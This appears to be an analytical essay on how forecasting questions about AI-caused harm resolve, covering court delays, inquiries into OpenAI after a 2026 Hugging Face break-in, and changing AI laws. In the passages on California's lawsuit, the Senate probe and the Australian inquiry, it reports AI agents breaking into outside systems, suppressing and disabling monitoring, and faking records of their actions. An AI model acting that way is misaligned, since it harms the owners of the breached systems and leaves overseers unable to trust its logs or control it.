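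On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and the company said it would appeal. The jury found that a defective product contributed to a death, but this would not settle every question about AI causing one. A 33 percent share would not be enough for a question that requires AI to be the primary cause, as Carlini's does, but it probably would be for one that requires only a material contribution.

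Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself on 28 February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on Character Technologies' app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on whether the chatbot caused the death.

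| Case | Step | Months after the harm | Finding that AI caused the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Settlement with relatives, March 2018 | Less than 1 | No |
| Uber | Safety Board's conclusions, November 2019 | 20 | Partly: software failures, but the driver's inattention was the probable cause |
| Uber | Driver's guilty plea, July 2023 | 64 | No |
| Tesla | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 75 | Yes, with 33 percent of the responsibility |
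| Character Technologies | Complaint, October 2024 | 8 | No |
| Character Technologies | Ruling that the case may proceed, May 2025 | 15 | No |
| Character Technologies | Settlement, January 2026 | 22 | No |

### How a two-year question fits these delays

Many forecasting questions run for about two years. Suppose that a harm is equally likely to happen in any month of a 24-month question, and that an official finding takes L months. Without extra time, only harms in the first 24 − L months can produce a finding before the deadline. A grace period, meaning extra time after the closing date for evidence to appear, of G months raises the share of harms that get a finding in time to

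(24 + G − L) / 24

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one.

| Time to a finding | No grace period | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months, as with the Safety Board | 17% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 months, as with the Uber driver's plea | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 75 months, as with the Tesla verdict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38% |

A question that requires a verdict like the one against Tesla must stay open for more than four years to count even a harm that occurs on its first day. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, and the pandemic slowed American courts during two of them. But even if courts worked twice as fast, a two-year question would close before most verdicts.

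No grace period helps if the case settles. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will cause a death of the relevant kind, a 90 percent chance that relatives then sue, a 10 percent chance that their case reaches a verdict, and a 50 percent chance that they win. The chance of a court finding is

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2.7 percent

These numbers are invented, but a low chance of reaching a verdict is realistic. Someone who mistook a 3 percent forecast on this question for the chance of a death would be badly misled.

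### California's case against OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to several official inquiries, and California's has gone furthest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

Sources disagree even on the month of the subpoena. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. The official notice, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), went online shortly before 11 p.m. on 30 September and described the subpoena as served "yesterday". Someone settling a question about events before October could therefore reach either answer, depending on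 which source they used.

The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that the testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. It is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

California could win this case without proving the kind of harm forecasters care about. A judge could find that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading even if the break-in had done no damage. International Business Times UK describes the nuisance claim as relying partly on potential harm. A judge will probably decide the case without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to one in Unfair Competition Law cases of this type. A question that asks for a "verdict" might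 therefore resolve No even if the state wins.

The complaint's title page cites the two laws behind these claims, not SB 53. A ruling could still involve SB 53 indirectly, since a business can break the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another statute. But if the state wins only on its claims about misleading statements, the court will not have decided whether a critical safety incident occurred.

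California's lawyers also write that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these were cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Another allegation may bear on SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta noted OpenAI's early October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents deceived the company to do this, their behaviour fits SB 53's deception category better than the break-in does, because they weren't taking a hacking test. Someone would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

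OpenAI disputes the state's case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### The other inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened its investigation in the summer. It confirmed this only on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A question asking whether the FTC would open an investigation before September would have seemed to resolve No, and that answer would have looked wrong weeks later.

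The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations and wants marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about safety incidents, Engadget reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A penalty might therefore concern advertising rather than a safety incident.

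US Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. The subcommittee does not appear to have published any findings by early December. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the company would comply, because it had given House members only some of the logs they requested, and late. Even if the Senate publishes a damning report, it can't rule that a company broke the law.

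Hawley relied on METR's independent but limited assessment. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not determine when the company learned what its agents were doing. They found faked records of the agents' actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but described the faking as small-scale. The assessment is still better evidence about deception than a complaint, because the researchers examined the transcripts and were not trying to win a case.

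The Australian parliament obtained an admission from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its old test records and found that one of its agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. It learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

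Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. At the time of the hearing, the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. In September, however, officials had told the responsible minister that the breach was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government released those documents on 23 November. It has set up a taskforce and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

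Here, OpenAI publicly admitted the facts less than four months after the event, far faster than any of the courts above made a finding. But an admission isn't a legal finding. Kwon conceded that the agent had got in and that OpenAI should have warned Australia sooner, but did not concede that the company had committed an offence.

| Inquiry | Latest public step by early December 2026 | What it has established |
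|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Lawsuit filed on 16 November | Allegations only |
| FTC | Subpoenas in mid-October | Nothing public yet |
| US Senate subcommittee | Answers due on 1 October | Nothing public yet |
| Australian parliament and government | Documents released on 23 November; government review under way | OpenAI's admission of the breach and of its delay |

### Enforcement of the AI laws

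No one appears to have brought a public enforcement case under SB 53 by early December 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the clearest public accusation, from a watchdog group called the Midas Project. The group claims that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. If true, this could violate SB 53 even without an incident. But the group can't enforce the law, and the headline presents the violation only as possible.

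The European Commission's enforcement powers began about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission does not appear to have announced any penalty or finding of a violation under the rules for general-purpose models.

States are using older laws instead. At least eight have sued OpenAI over harm to people who used its chatbot, and the allegations include that the chatbot coached some of them to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press. These consumer protection cases do not enforce the new AI statutes, but a question about "state enforcement against an AI company" would count them and would already have resolved Yes.

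### False no and false yes

A false no happens when the event occurs but the finding comes after the question closes, or never comes. Suppose a forecaster had asked in January 2019, *Will a car's driver-assistance system contribute to a death before 2021, according to a court?* The Key Largo crash happened that April, but a jury didn't find Tesla partly responsible until 2025. The question would have resolved No in January 2021, and the forecasters who correctly expected such a death would have scored worst.

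Treating an early official opinion as final can produce the same error. A resolver who relied on the Australian briefing in September would have concluded that the Medicare breach raised no legal issue, although the government had not yet decided.

A question can be wrongly resolved yes when someone mistakes an allegation for a finding. The judge in Garcia's case decided only that the claims could go forward, but a headline saying that a judge ruled against an AI company is easily read as a finding that its product killed someone. Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents could mislead in the same way, because it sounds like the result of an investigation but comes from one side of a lawsuit.

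A yes based on a verdict can also prove false if an appeal court overturns the verdict after the question has closed. False yeses and false noes don't cancel out, because a strict resolver will produce mostly false noes and a lenient one mostly false yeses. Forecasters therefore have to guess which kind of resolver they will get.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a grace period, with separate deadlines for the event and the evidence. For example, *Will an AI system contribute to the death of at least one person before 1 January 2029, according to a verdict, a court judgment or an official accident investigation published before 1 January 2034?* Including accident investigations matters because the Safety Board took 20 months, while the Tesla jury took 75. However, the question can't resolve No until 2034, and by then many forecasters will have lost interest.

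A question can instead name one procedural step, such as *Will a court rule before 1 January 2029 that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance?* This is easy to resolve, but it is only about a lawsuit. The criteria should say what happens if the parties settle, the case moves to another court, or an appeal court reverses the ruling. If the parties settle, resolving the question as No is better than annulling it, because forecasters can estimate the chance of a settlement in advance and annulment would remove most lawsuits from the record.

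Questions about early legal steps also work, as long as nobody treats those steps as evidence of harm. The question *Will California's Attorney General sue a frontier developer over a hacking incident before 2027?* would have resolved Yes on 16 November. It would have tested how well forecasters understood Attorney General Bonta rather than their knowledge of AI.

An expert panel can decide sooner than a court, and the criteria can let it rely on admissions and independent investigations. By mid-October 2026, a panel would have had OpenAI's confirmation of the break-in, METR's assessment and Kwon's testimony in Sydney, enough to decide whether an AI system entered other people's computers without permission. The panel would have found it much harder to decide whether any of this was a critical safety incident, and could have waited for better evidence until the grace period ran out. The criteria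 should also make the panel's decision final, so that a judge's ruling in 2031 doesn't reopen a question settled in 2027.

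## What happens to a question when the law behind it changes?

A long grace period gives courts time to act, but it also gives legislators time to change the law a question cites. Since 2024, California's governor has vetoed SB 1047, New York has replaced its AI law, and the EU has postponed parts of the AI Act. Members of Congress have also proposed overriding the state laws altogether.

A question writer can tie a question to a law in three ways:

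- cite the law "as amended", so that the question follows every later change;
- cite the text as it stood on a fixed date, as in the earlier question about how SB 53 defined a critical safety incident on 1 December 2026;
- copy the text into the resolution criteria, so that nobody has to look up the law.

A question that gives only the law's name leaves the platform's staff to guess between the first two.

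### A veto: SB 1047

Fortune reported that California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9 in August 2024. Governor Newsom's veto on 29 September settled whether the bill would become law, and Manifold's question *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* resolved No the same day.

The veto did more harm to questions about what would happen under the law. Manifold's *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier* linked to one that asked whether AI would do $500 million of damage before 2027 if SB 1047 became law. Conditional questions like this are usually annulled when the condition fails, so after the veto, nothing AI did in 2025 or 2026 could show whether a forecast on it was right.

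The condition is reasonable if the aim was to learn how the law would affect the risk. But it was no use to a forecaster who only wanted to know whether AI would cause a $500 million disaster, since that could happen with or without the bill.

Copying a law's text into a question doesn't help if the question still depends on the law passing. Manifold's *If passed, will SB 1047 "cover" models/fine-tuned models from more than 10* asked how many organisations' models the bill would cover in 2029. Its creator included the bill's whole definition of a covered model, but added that a veto would annul the question. The question resolved N/A on 22 October.

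Another question on Manifold was whether, if SB 1047 did not pass, an open-source model that the bill would have covered would exist by 1 January 2027. This question can still be resolved after the veto because the bill's text is public and forecasters can check models against it.

Copied text can also refer to things that don't exist yet. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the computing threshold by regulation from 1 January 2027, and the threshold would have been 10^26 operations until the agency set a new one. If Newsom had signed the bill instead of vetoing it, the question about 2029 might have depended on a regulation that nobody had written when the question opened.

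A question that cites SB 1047 "as amended" refers to no existing law, so staff would have to annul it. A question that cites the bill "as the legislature passed it in August 2024", or copies its definition of critical harm, still works. The drawback is that no court will rule on what "materially enabled" means in the bill, and no agency will collect reports under it.

### A replacement: the RAISE Act

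A replaced law can be more confusing than a vetoed bill, because the name stays the same. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, its central term was "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed that text and replaced it with a version whose central term is "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 50 people.

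Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* (2025) asked how far the bill would get by that date. Its creator, anticipating amendments, said that a much weaker version would still count as the same bill but a "fundamentally different" one would not. On 11 December the creator added that if a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 replaced the bill, the question would resolve as though the RAISE Act had never passed the legislature.

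Eight days later Hochul signed, and the creator was no longer sure how to resolve the question. The creator believed the signed bill had little in common with the original, and sold a position in the market to avoid having a stake in the result. The creator then proposed asking Claude and ChatGPT to compare the texts, and polling colleagues if the models disagreed. Both models' answers were "Has become law", and the question resolved that way on 9 January 2026.

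That was probably the right answer, but for a simpler reason. The amendment published by the New York State Senate repeals the text of the legislature's original bills, S. 6953-B and A. 6453-B. So Hochul signed the old version, which included critical harm, in December. The creator had told traders that the "B" version on the Senate's website was not the final text. The version with California's definitions became law almost three months after the question's deadline.

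Suppose the question *Will a critical harm, as defined in the RAISE Act, occur before 2030?* had opened on 1 February 2026. If the question follows the Act as amended, the term "critical harm" no longer appears there. Staff could annul the question or treat "catastrophic risk" as the replacement term. Using the new term would change some answers from no to yes and others from yes to no. A chemical attack that seriously injures 70 people falls short of the old threshold but meets the new one. The earlier example of an unsupervised model that recklessly releases gas and kills 120 people could count under the old text but probably not under the new one, which doesn't list manslaughter.

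Citing the Act by date works only if the wording identifies the right version. The Act "as signed on 19 December 2025" defined critical harm, but the Act "as in force on 1 February 2026" did not, because the first version never took effect. Readers would still have to find the repealed text, and the confusion over the "B" version shows that even a careful person can pick the wrong one. Copying the definition into the question avoids both problems.

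### A delay: the EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for hiring, credit and policing systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The postponement indirectly affects Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents. The article is in the Act's chapter on monitoring products after sale, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed chapter on those systems. On the most natural reading, nobody has to report under Article 73 until those rules apply. The separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, in Article 55, doesn't depend on those rules.

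Suppose a forecaster had asked in January 2026, *Will a provider report a serious incident under Article 73 before 1 January 2028?* On the original timetable, the duty would have covered hiring, credit and policing systems for 517 days of that period. It now covers them for 30. If reports arrive independently and on average once every 100 days, the chance of at least one falls from

1 − e^(−517/100) = 99 percent

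to

1 − e^(−30/100) = 26 percent

The true figure is even lower, since a provider that learns of an incident in late December could report it in January. A forecaster who gave 95 percent in January 2026 could be badly wrong without having misjudged anything about AI.

Changing how this question cites the law doesn't fix it. If it follows the Act as amended, the window shrinks to 30 days. If it cites the January 2026 text, it refers to a duty that the EU withdrew before the duty took effect, so the answer is probably No. Copying Article 73 into the criteria doesn't make any company file a report. A question about whether a serious incident has happened is much safer, because a patient's death can meet the definition in Article 3(49) whether or not anyone has to report it.

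A forecaster who wants to ask about reports can set a relative deadline, such as *within 12 months of the date on which Article 73 first applies to hiring systems*. The question then stays valid however long the law is delayed, but nobody knows when it will close. If the EU postponed the rules again, forecasters might wait years for a score.

### Preemption: Congress and the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act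 eight days later.

Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* (2025) counts only a federal statute that is in effect, not executive orders, agency rules or court decisions. It also includes a warning that "SB 53" is ambiguous, because California reuses bill numbers and another SB 53, on storing firearms, became law in 2024.

Three federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would create national rules on AI incidents. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Later that month, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill on reporting, described in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. Obernolte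 followed in July with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which copies much of SB 53's definition.

| | Great American AI Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 June 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 22 July 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Not part of the published account | Same thresholds, from a single incident |
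| Causal link | Harm "as a result of" a frontier model's conduct | Not part of the published account | Developer's work will "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Incidents to report | Unauthorised access to weights; failed safeguards; loss of control | Evading oversight or safeguards; unauthorised access to weights; weapons, cyber and other public threats | Unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deceiving the developer |
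| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | None mentioned | New duties on developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft, not enacted | Introduced, not enacted | Drafted as a House bill, not enacted |

Bills that have not become law expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors can introduce them again, but under new numbers and perhaps with different wording, so anyone writing a question about "the FRONTIER Act" should state whether a successor counts.

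The FRONTIER Act's most important difference from SB 53 is that it doesn't require an injury for stolen weights or loss of control to count as a critical safety incident. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face were out of OpenAI's control, the break-in would qualify under the federal bill, although it probably didn't under California's law. The bill's text is dated one day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but the June draft had already left out the injury condition. If Congress passed the bill, a question about "a critical safety incident under whichever law applies" could go from a likely No to a likely Yes without any change in how AI behaves.

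The bills also define large developers differently. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to spare smaller companies. The federal FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could therefore count as large under the federal bill but not under California's.

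Even if one of these bills passed, people could disagree about whether it preempted SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they have applied since January 2026. But that reading would leave in force a law that Congress apparently meant to displace, and a court would have to decide whether to accept it.

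The June draft would split SB 53 differently, preempting state laws on what a developer does before releasing a model but not on what happens afterwards. California could probably still demand a report when a model in a customer's warehouse injures someone, but perhaps not when an unreleased model escapes from a test. Cal OES would keep publishing totals, but they would omit some of the most worrying incidents. The preemption clause would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, and reports of those incidents might then resume.

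Preemption doesn't alter the wording of a state law. SB 53 would stay in California's code, so a question about whether an event meets its definition could still resolve under all three kinds of citation. Questions about reports are more exposed. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the Cal OES report published in 2029 will show at least one incident if SB 53 is still enforceable, a 10 percent chance if it isn't, and a 20 percent chance of preemption by then. The forecast should be

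0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 50 percent

Ten points of the gap between that forecast and 60 percent come from a guess about whether Congress will preempt the law. If the criteria annul the question upon preemption, the forecaster can give 60 percent.

Manifold's question writers have handled this risk in different ways. The question on the RAISE Act's status ignored preemption, so the act would still have counted as a law even if Congress had blocked it. *Will California's AI training data transparency law go into effect in 2026?* resolves as false if the law is repealed, preempted or blocked by a court. Either rule is fair if forecasters know about it before they start.

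### Changes that attract less attention

SB 53's definitions could also change gradually. The California Assembly's analysis describes the Department of Technology's yearly review of who the law covers as guidance, so only the legislature can change the law. But a change to the coverage rules can alter the answer to a question about disasters, even if the definition of catastrophic risk stays the same. If legislators raised the computing threshold to 10^27 operations, the earlier chemical attack that injured 60 people would no longer count as a critical safety incident, because the model took only 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

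The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. A question that cites this Act "as amended" should therefore also mention regulations. For example, Manifold's *Assuming SB 1047 is passed, will the "compute threshold" of 10^26 flop* would have resolved Yes only if legislators rewrote the text of the law, although the final bill let an agency raise the computing threshold on its own.

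California and New York can accept federal reports in place of their own, but only under federal rules roughly as strict as the state's. If California did so, the Cal OES count could fall. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report. New York allows 72 hours, so it might refuse reports made under the act, while California allows 15 days and could accept them more easily.

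New York's count could rise instead, because the state requires copies of the federal reports. A federal rule could cover events that aren't critical safety incidents under the RAISE Act, and the office would receive copies of those reports too.

The most likely change is an amendment to SB 53. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company describing these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The break-in would very likely qualify, and a failed attempt might too, because of the word "could". The governor's office made its own recommendations in November, including the 48-hour deadline. The legislature does not appear to have amended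 SB 53 by early December 2026.

Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year, so an amendment passed in 2027 would probably apply from 2028. Suppose a model breaks into a company in June 2027 without hurting anyone, and the question *Will a critical safety incident, as defined in SB 53 as amended, occur before 2030?* is still open. Staff who apply the law in force on the day of the break-in would probably say that it doesn't qualify. Staff who apply the law in force when they settle the question might count it under the amended definition. A question that says "as amended" therefore also needs to specify which day's law applies.

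### What each kind of citation costs

The first three results columns below are for a question about whether a particular kind of event has happened, and the last is for a question about how many reports officials receive.

| Change in the law | Law "as amended" | Text on a fixed date | Text copied into the question | Question about reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Annulled | Works if it cites the bill as passed | Works | No reports will exist |
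| Replacement | Annulled, or settled on a different definition | Works if it cites the Act as signed | Works | Reports follow the new definition |
| Delay | Works | Works | Works | Reports start later |
| Preemption | Works | Works | Works | Reports may fall or stop |
| Amendment | Settled on the new definition | Settled on the old definition | Settled on the old definition | Reports follow the new definition |

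If a question follows the law as amended, its terms keep the meaning that officials, companies and newspapers give them, and the question improves if California repairs a flaw in SB 53. But people who made forecasts under the old definition may lose points because legislators changed it, and a probability from 2026 no longer measures the same thing as one from 2028.

Citing the law as of a fixed date keeps a question's meaning stable and its text short, but every reader has to find an old version of the law. Many will look up the current one instead, and some will notice the mistake only when the question resolves.

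Copying the legal text into the question saves readers from looking it up but makes the question long. Legal definitions depend on other definitions, and a writer who leaves one out, or forgets the separate exclusion for falls in share value, may change the result. Official interpretation of the law can also diverge from the copied text. For example, the criteria should specify whether a 2028 court ruling on the meaning of "loss of control" in SB 53 would affect a question that quotes the same words.

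For a question about an event, copying the legal text into the criteria is usually worth the extra length, as long as the criteria also name the law and the date of the text so that readers can check it. A question about reports is better tied to the law as amended, because companies will file under the current rules whatever the question quotes. Its criteria then need a rule for what happens if the duty to report disappears. One workable rule is to annul the question if the duty applies for less than half of the period the question covers. That would have annulled the Article 73 question above, which is fairer than scoring forecasters on the last 30 days.

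## What do official designations in other fields teach?

If a forecasting question relies on an AI law, legislators may change the law, and someone at the platform must still decide whether its wording fits the facts. In other fields, official bodies make that decision. They announce that an event was a terrorist act, a recession or a famine, and a forecaster can ask whether they will make the announcement. Seven such designations already exist, and each has at some point differed from what most people would say had happened.

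### An act of terrorism that nobody certified

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing the cost of a large attack. The Act applies to an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it.

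*Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the test for certifying an act of terrorism. The act must be violent or dangerous, and part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. It must also cause at least $5 million of insured losses in the types of insurance the law covers. The Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security before certifying an act.

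On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Treasury never certified the attack as an act of terrorism. According to GAO, the insured losses that counted came to $2.1 million, less than half the minimum for certification. Health and life insurance losses don't count under the law, which helps explain why the total was so small despite the number of injuries.

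Treasury reviewed the Boston Marathon bombing internally but did not announce the review or its outcome. In September 2014, 17 months after the attack, Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the department might still not have made a conclusive determination. The lack of an announcement also caused difficulty for reporters. *US Treasury Has Not Determined Boston Marathon Bombings Were ‘Act of Terrorism’* (Levenson) corrected an earlier version, which said that Treasury had ruled the bombing was not terrorism when it had made no ruling.

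The uncertainty hurt businesses whether or not they had bought terrorism cover. Those with cover could not collect, because their policies typically paid only for certified acts. Those without it risked losing their ordinary claims if Treasury certified the bombing later, since standard policies generally exclude terrorism (risk managers' group quoted in Claims Journal). In 2015 the same group asked for a decision within 60 to 90 days of an event (Insurance Journal, 2015). Treasury refused to set a timetable because it wanted the flexibility to gather information. Its rules now require a public notice within 30 days of the start of a formal review, but set no deadline for starting one. The British Treasury, by contrast, has 21 days to decide once the administrator of Britain's terrorism insurance scheme asks it to.

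By October 2026, 24 years after the law passed, Treasury had not certified any attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). A forecaster should therefore give a very low probability to a certified act of terrorism next year, but could infer almost nothing from it about the chance of an attack. The certification criteria may also change. In June 2026, the House passed a bill that would raise the minimum loss to $10 million starting in 2029 and require more public notice. The Senate's version, passed in September, extends the program without those changes.

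### Covid-19 in January 2020

The International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds almost every country, allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This is roughly an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General decides after receiving advice from a committee of experts.

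The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. Its chair told reporters the 16 members were split "50/50, even", according to ContagionLive. The committee met again the next day, when China had 557 confirmed cases, and remained divided. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then declined to declare an emergency. He said the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one (Healio's *WHO* (2020)).

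WHO's Director-General declared the COVID-19 outbreak an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after he had declined to. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) gives 7,711 confirmed cases in China by then and 83 in 18 other countries, three of which had seen the virus pass from person to person. A question about whether WHO would declare an emergency would have resolved No with a deadline of 25 January and Yes with a deadline of 31 January. Reading the No as evidence that the virus was under control would have been a serious mistake.

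The evidence changed during that week, but the form of the label also mattered. WHO (2020) recorded after the January 23 meeting that several members thought it too early to declare an emergency because of the designation's "restrictive and binary nature". The committee suggested an intermediate level of alert. With only two options, a committee will sometimes decline to designate an event that its members find very worrying.

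Questions about whether WHO would "declare a pandemic" had a different problem, because the regulations had no such category at the time. Many people took Tedros's description of Covid-19 as a pandemic on 11 March as the formal declaration, but the highest alarm available was the emergency declared in January. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 (WHO's *Africa*) added a "pandemic emergency". Under the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), this requires a communicable disease that meets four conditions. The first three are that it is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, and for each of these a high risk is enough. The fourth is that it requires a rapid international response across whole governments and societies.

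In May 2026, WHO's director-general, Tedros, declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda but said the outbreak did not meet the criteria for the new category, a pandemic emergency (TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026)). This explicit statement helps forecasters because they don't have to infer the answer from WHO's silence. Laboratories had confirmed only ten cases in the two countries, although there were hundreds of suspected cases.

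Tedros made this declaration before the committee met, which he said no Director-General had done before (The Whistler's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*). A forecaster who had learned from 2020 that WHO waits for a committee, and that the committee hesitates, would have been surprised. Such caution would have looked odd in hindsight. According to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, and WHO extended the emergency the next day.

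### Recessions that end before anyone announces them

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit, dates American recessions. The government publishes no list of its own. NBER defines a recession as a marked fall in activity that reaches most parts of the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee judges this mainly from monthly figures such as income and employment, with no fixed rule for weighing them.

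The three parts of the definition can also compensate for one another. The 2020 slump lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread. Newspapers often use a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling output, which can give a different result. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* notes that the 2001 recession did not include two such quarters in a row.

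The committee works slowly. Since its creation in 1978, it has announced the start of six recessions, 4 to 12 months after the economy peaked and just over 7 months after on average. It announced the end of a recession 8 to 21 months after the recession ended, and about 15 months after on average. In April 1991 the committee announced that a recession had begun the previous July, but it later dated the end of that recession to March 1991. The recession it announced in June 2020 was also already over.

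Suppose a question asks whether the American economy will peak in 2027, according to NBER, and resolves on the last day of that year. If a peak is equally likely in any month, and the delay is equally likely to be any of the six on record, there are 12 × 6 = 72 combinations. The announcement arrives in time in only

8 + 7 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 0 = 28

of them, or 39 percent. If the platform waits until the end of 2028, all 72 arrive in time. Courts need far longer grace periods, and their delays are much less regular.

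The committee's slowness also makes its dates less likely to change. It waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, and it has not changed an announced date since 1978. A platform that settles a question on an NBER announcement can be fairly confident that the answer will stand.

### Fukushima's three ratings

Nuclear regulators use an international scale with seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains the scale, but the country where an accident happens assigns the rating.

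A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Japan's regulator gave the accident a provisional rating of 4 and raised it to 5 on 18 March. On 12 April, 32 days after the tsunami, it raised the rating to 7, the same level as Chernobyl. The April increase reflected a new estimate of the radioactive release, most of which had happened in March. The estimate was 370,000 terabecquerels, and level 7 begins at several tens of thousands. The regulator had also rated the reactors separately at first, which raises the "single incident" problem of deciding what counts as one event.

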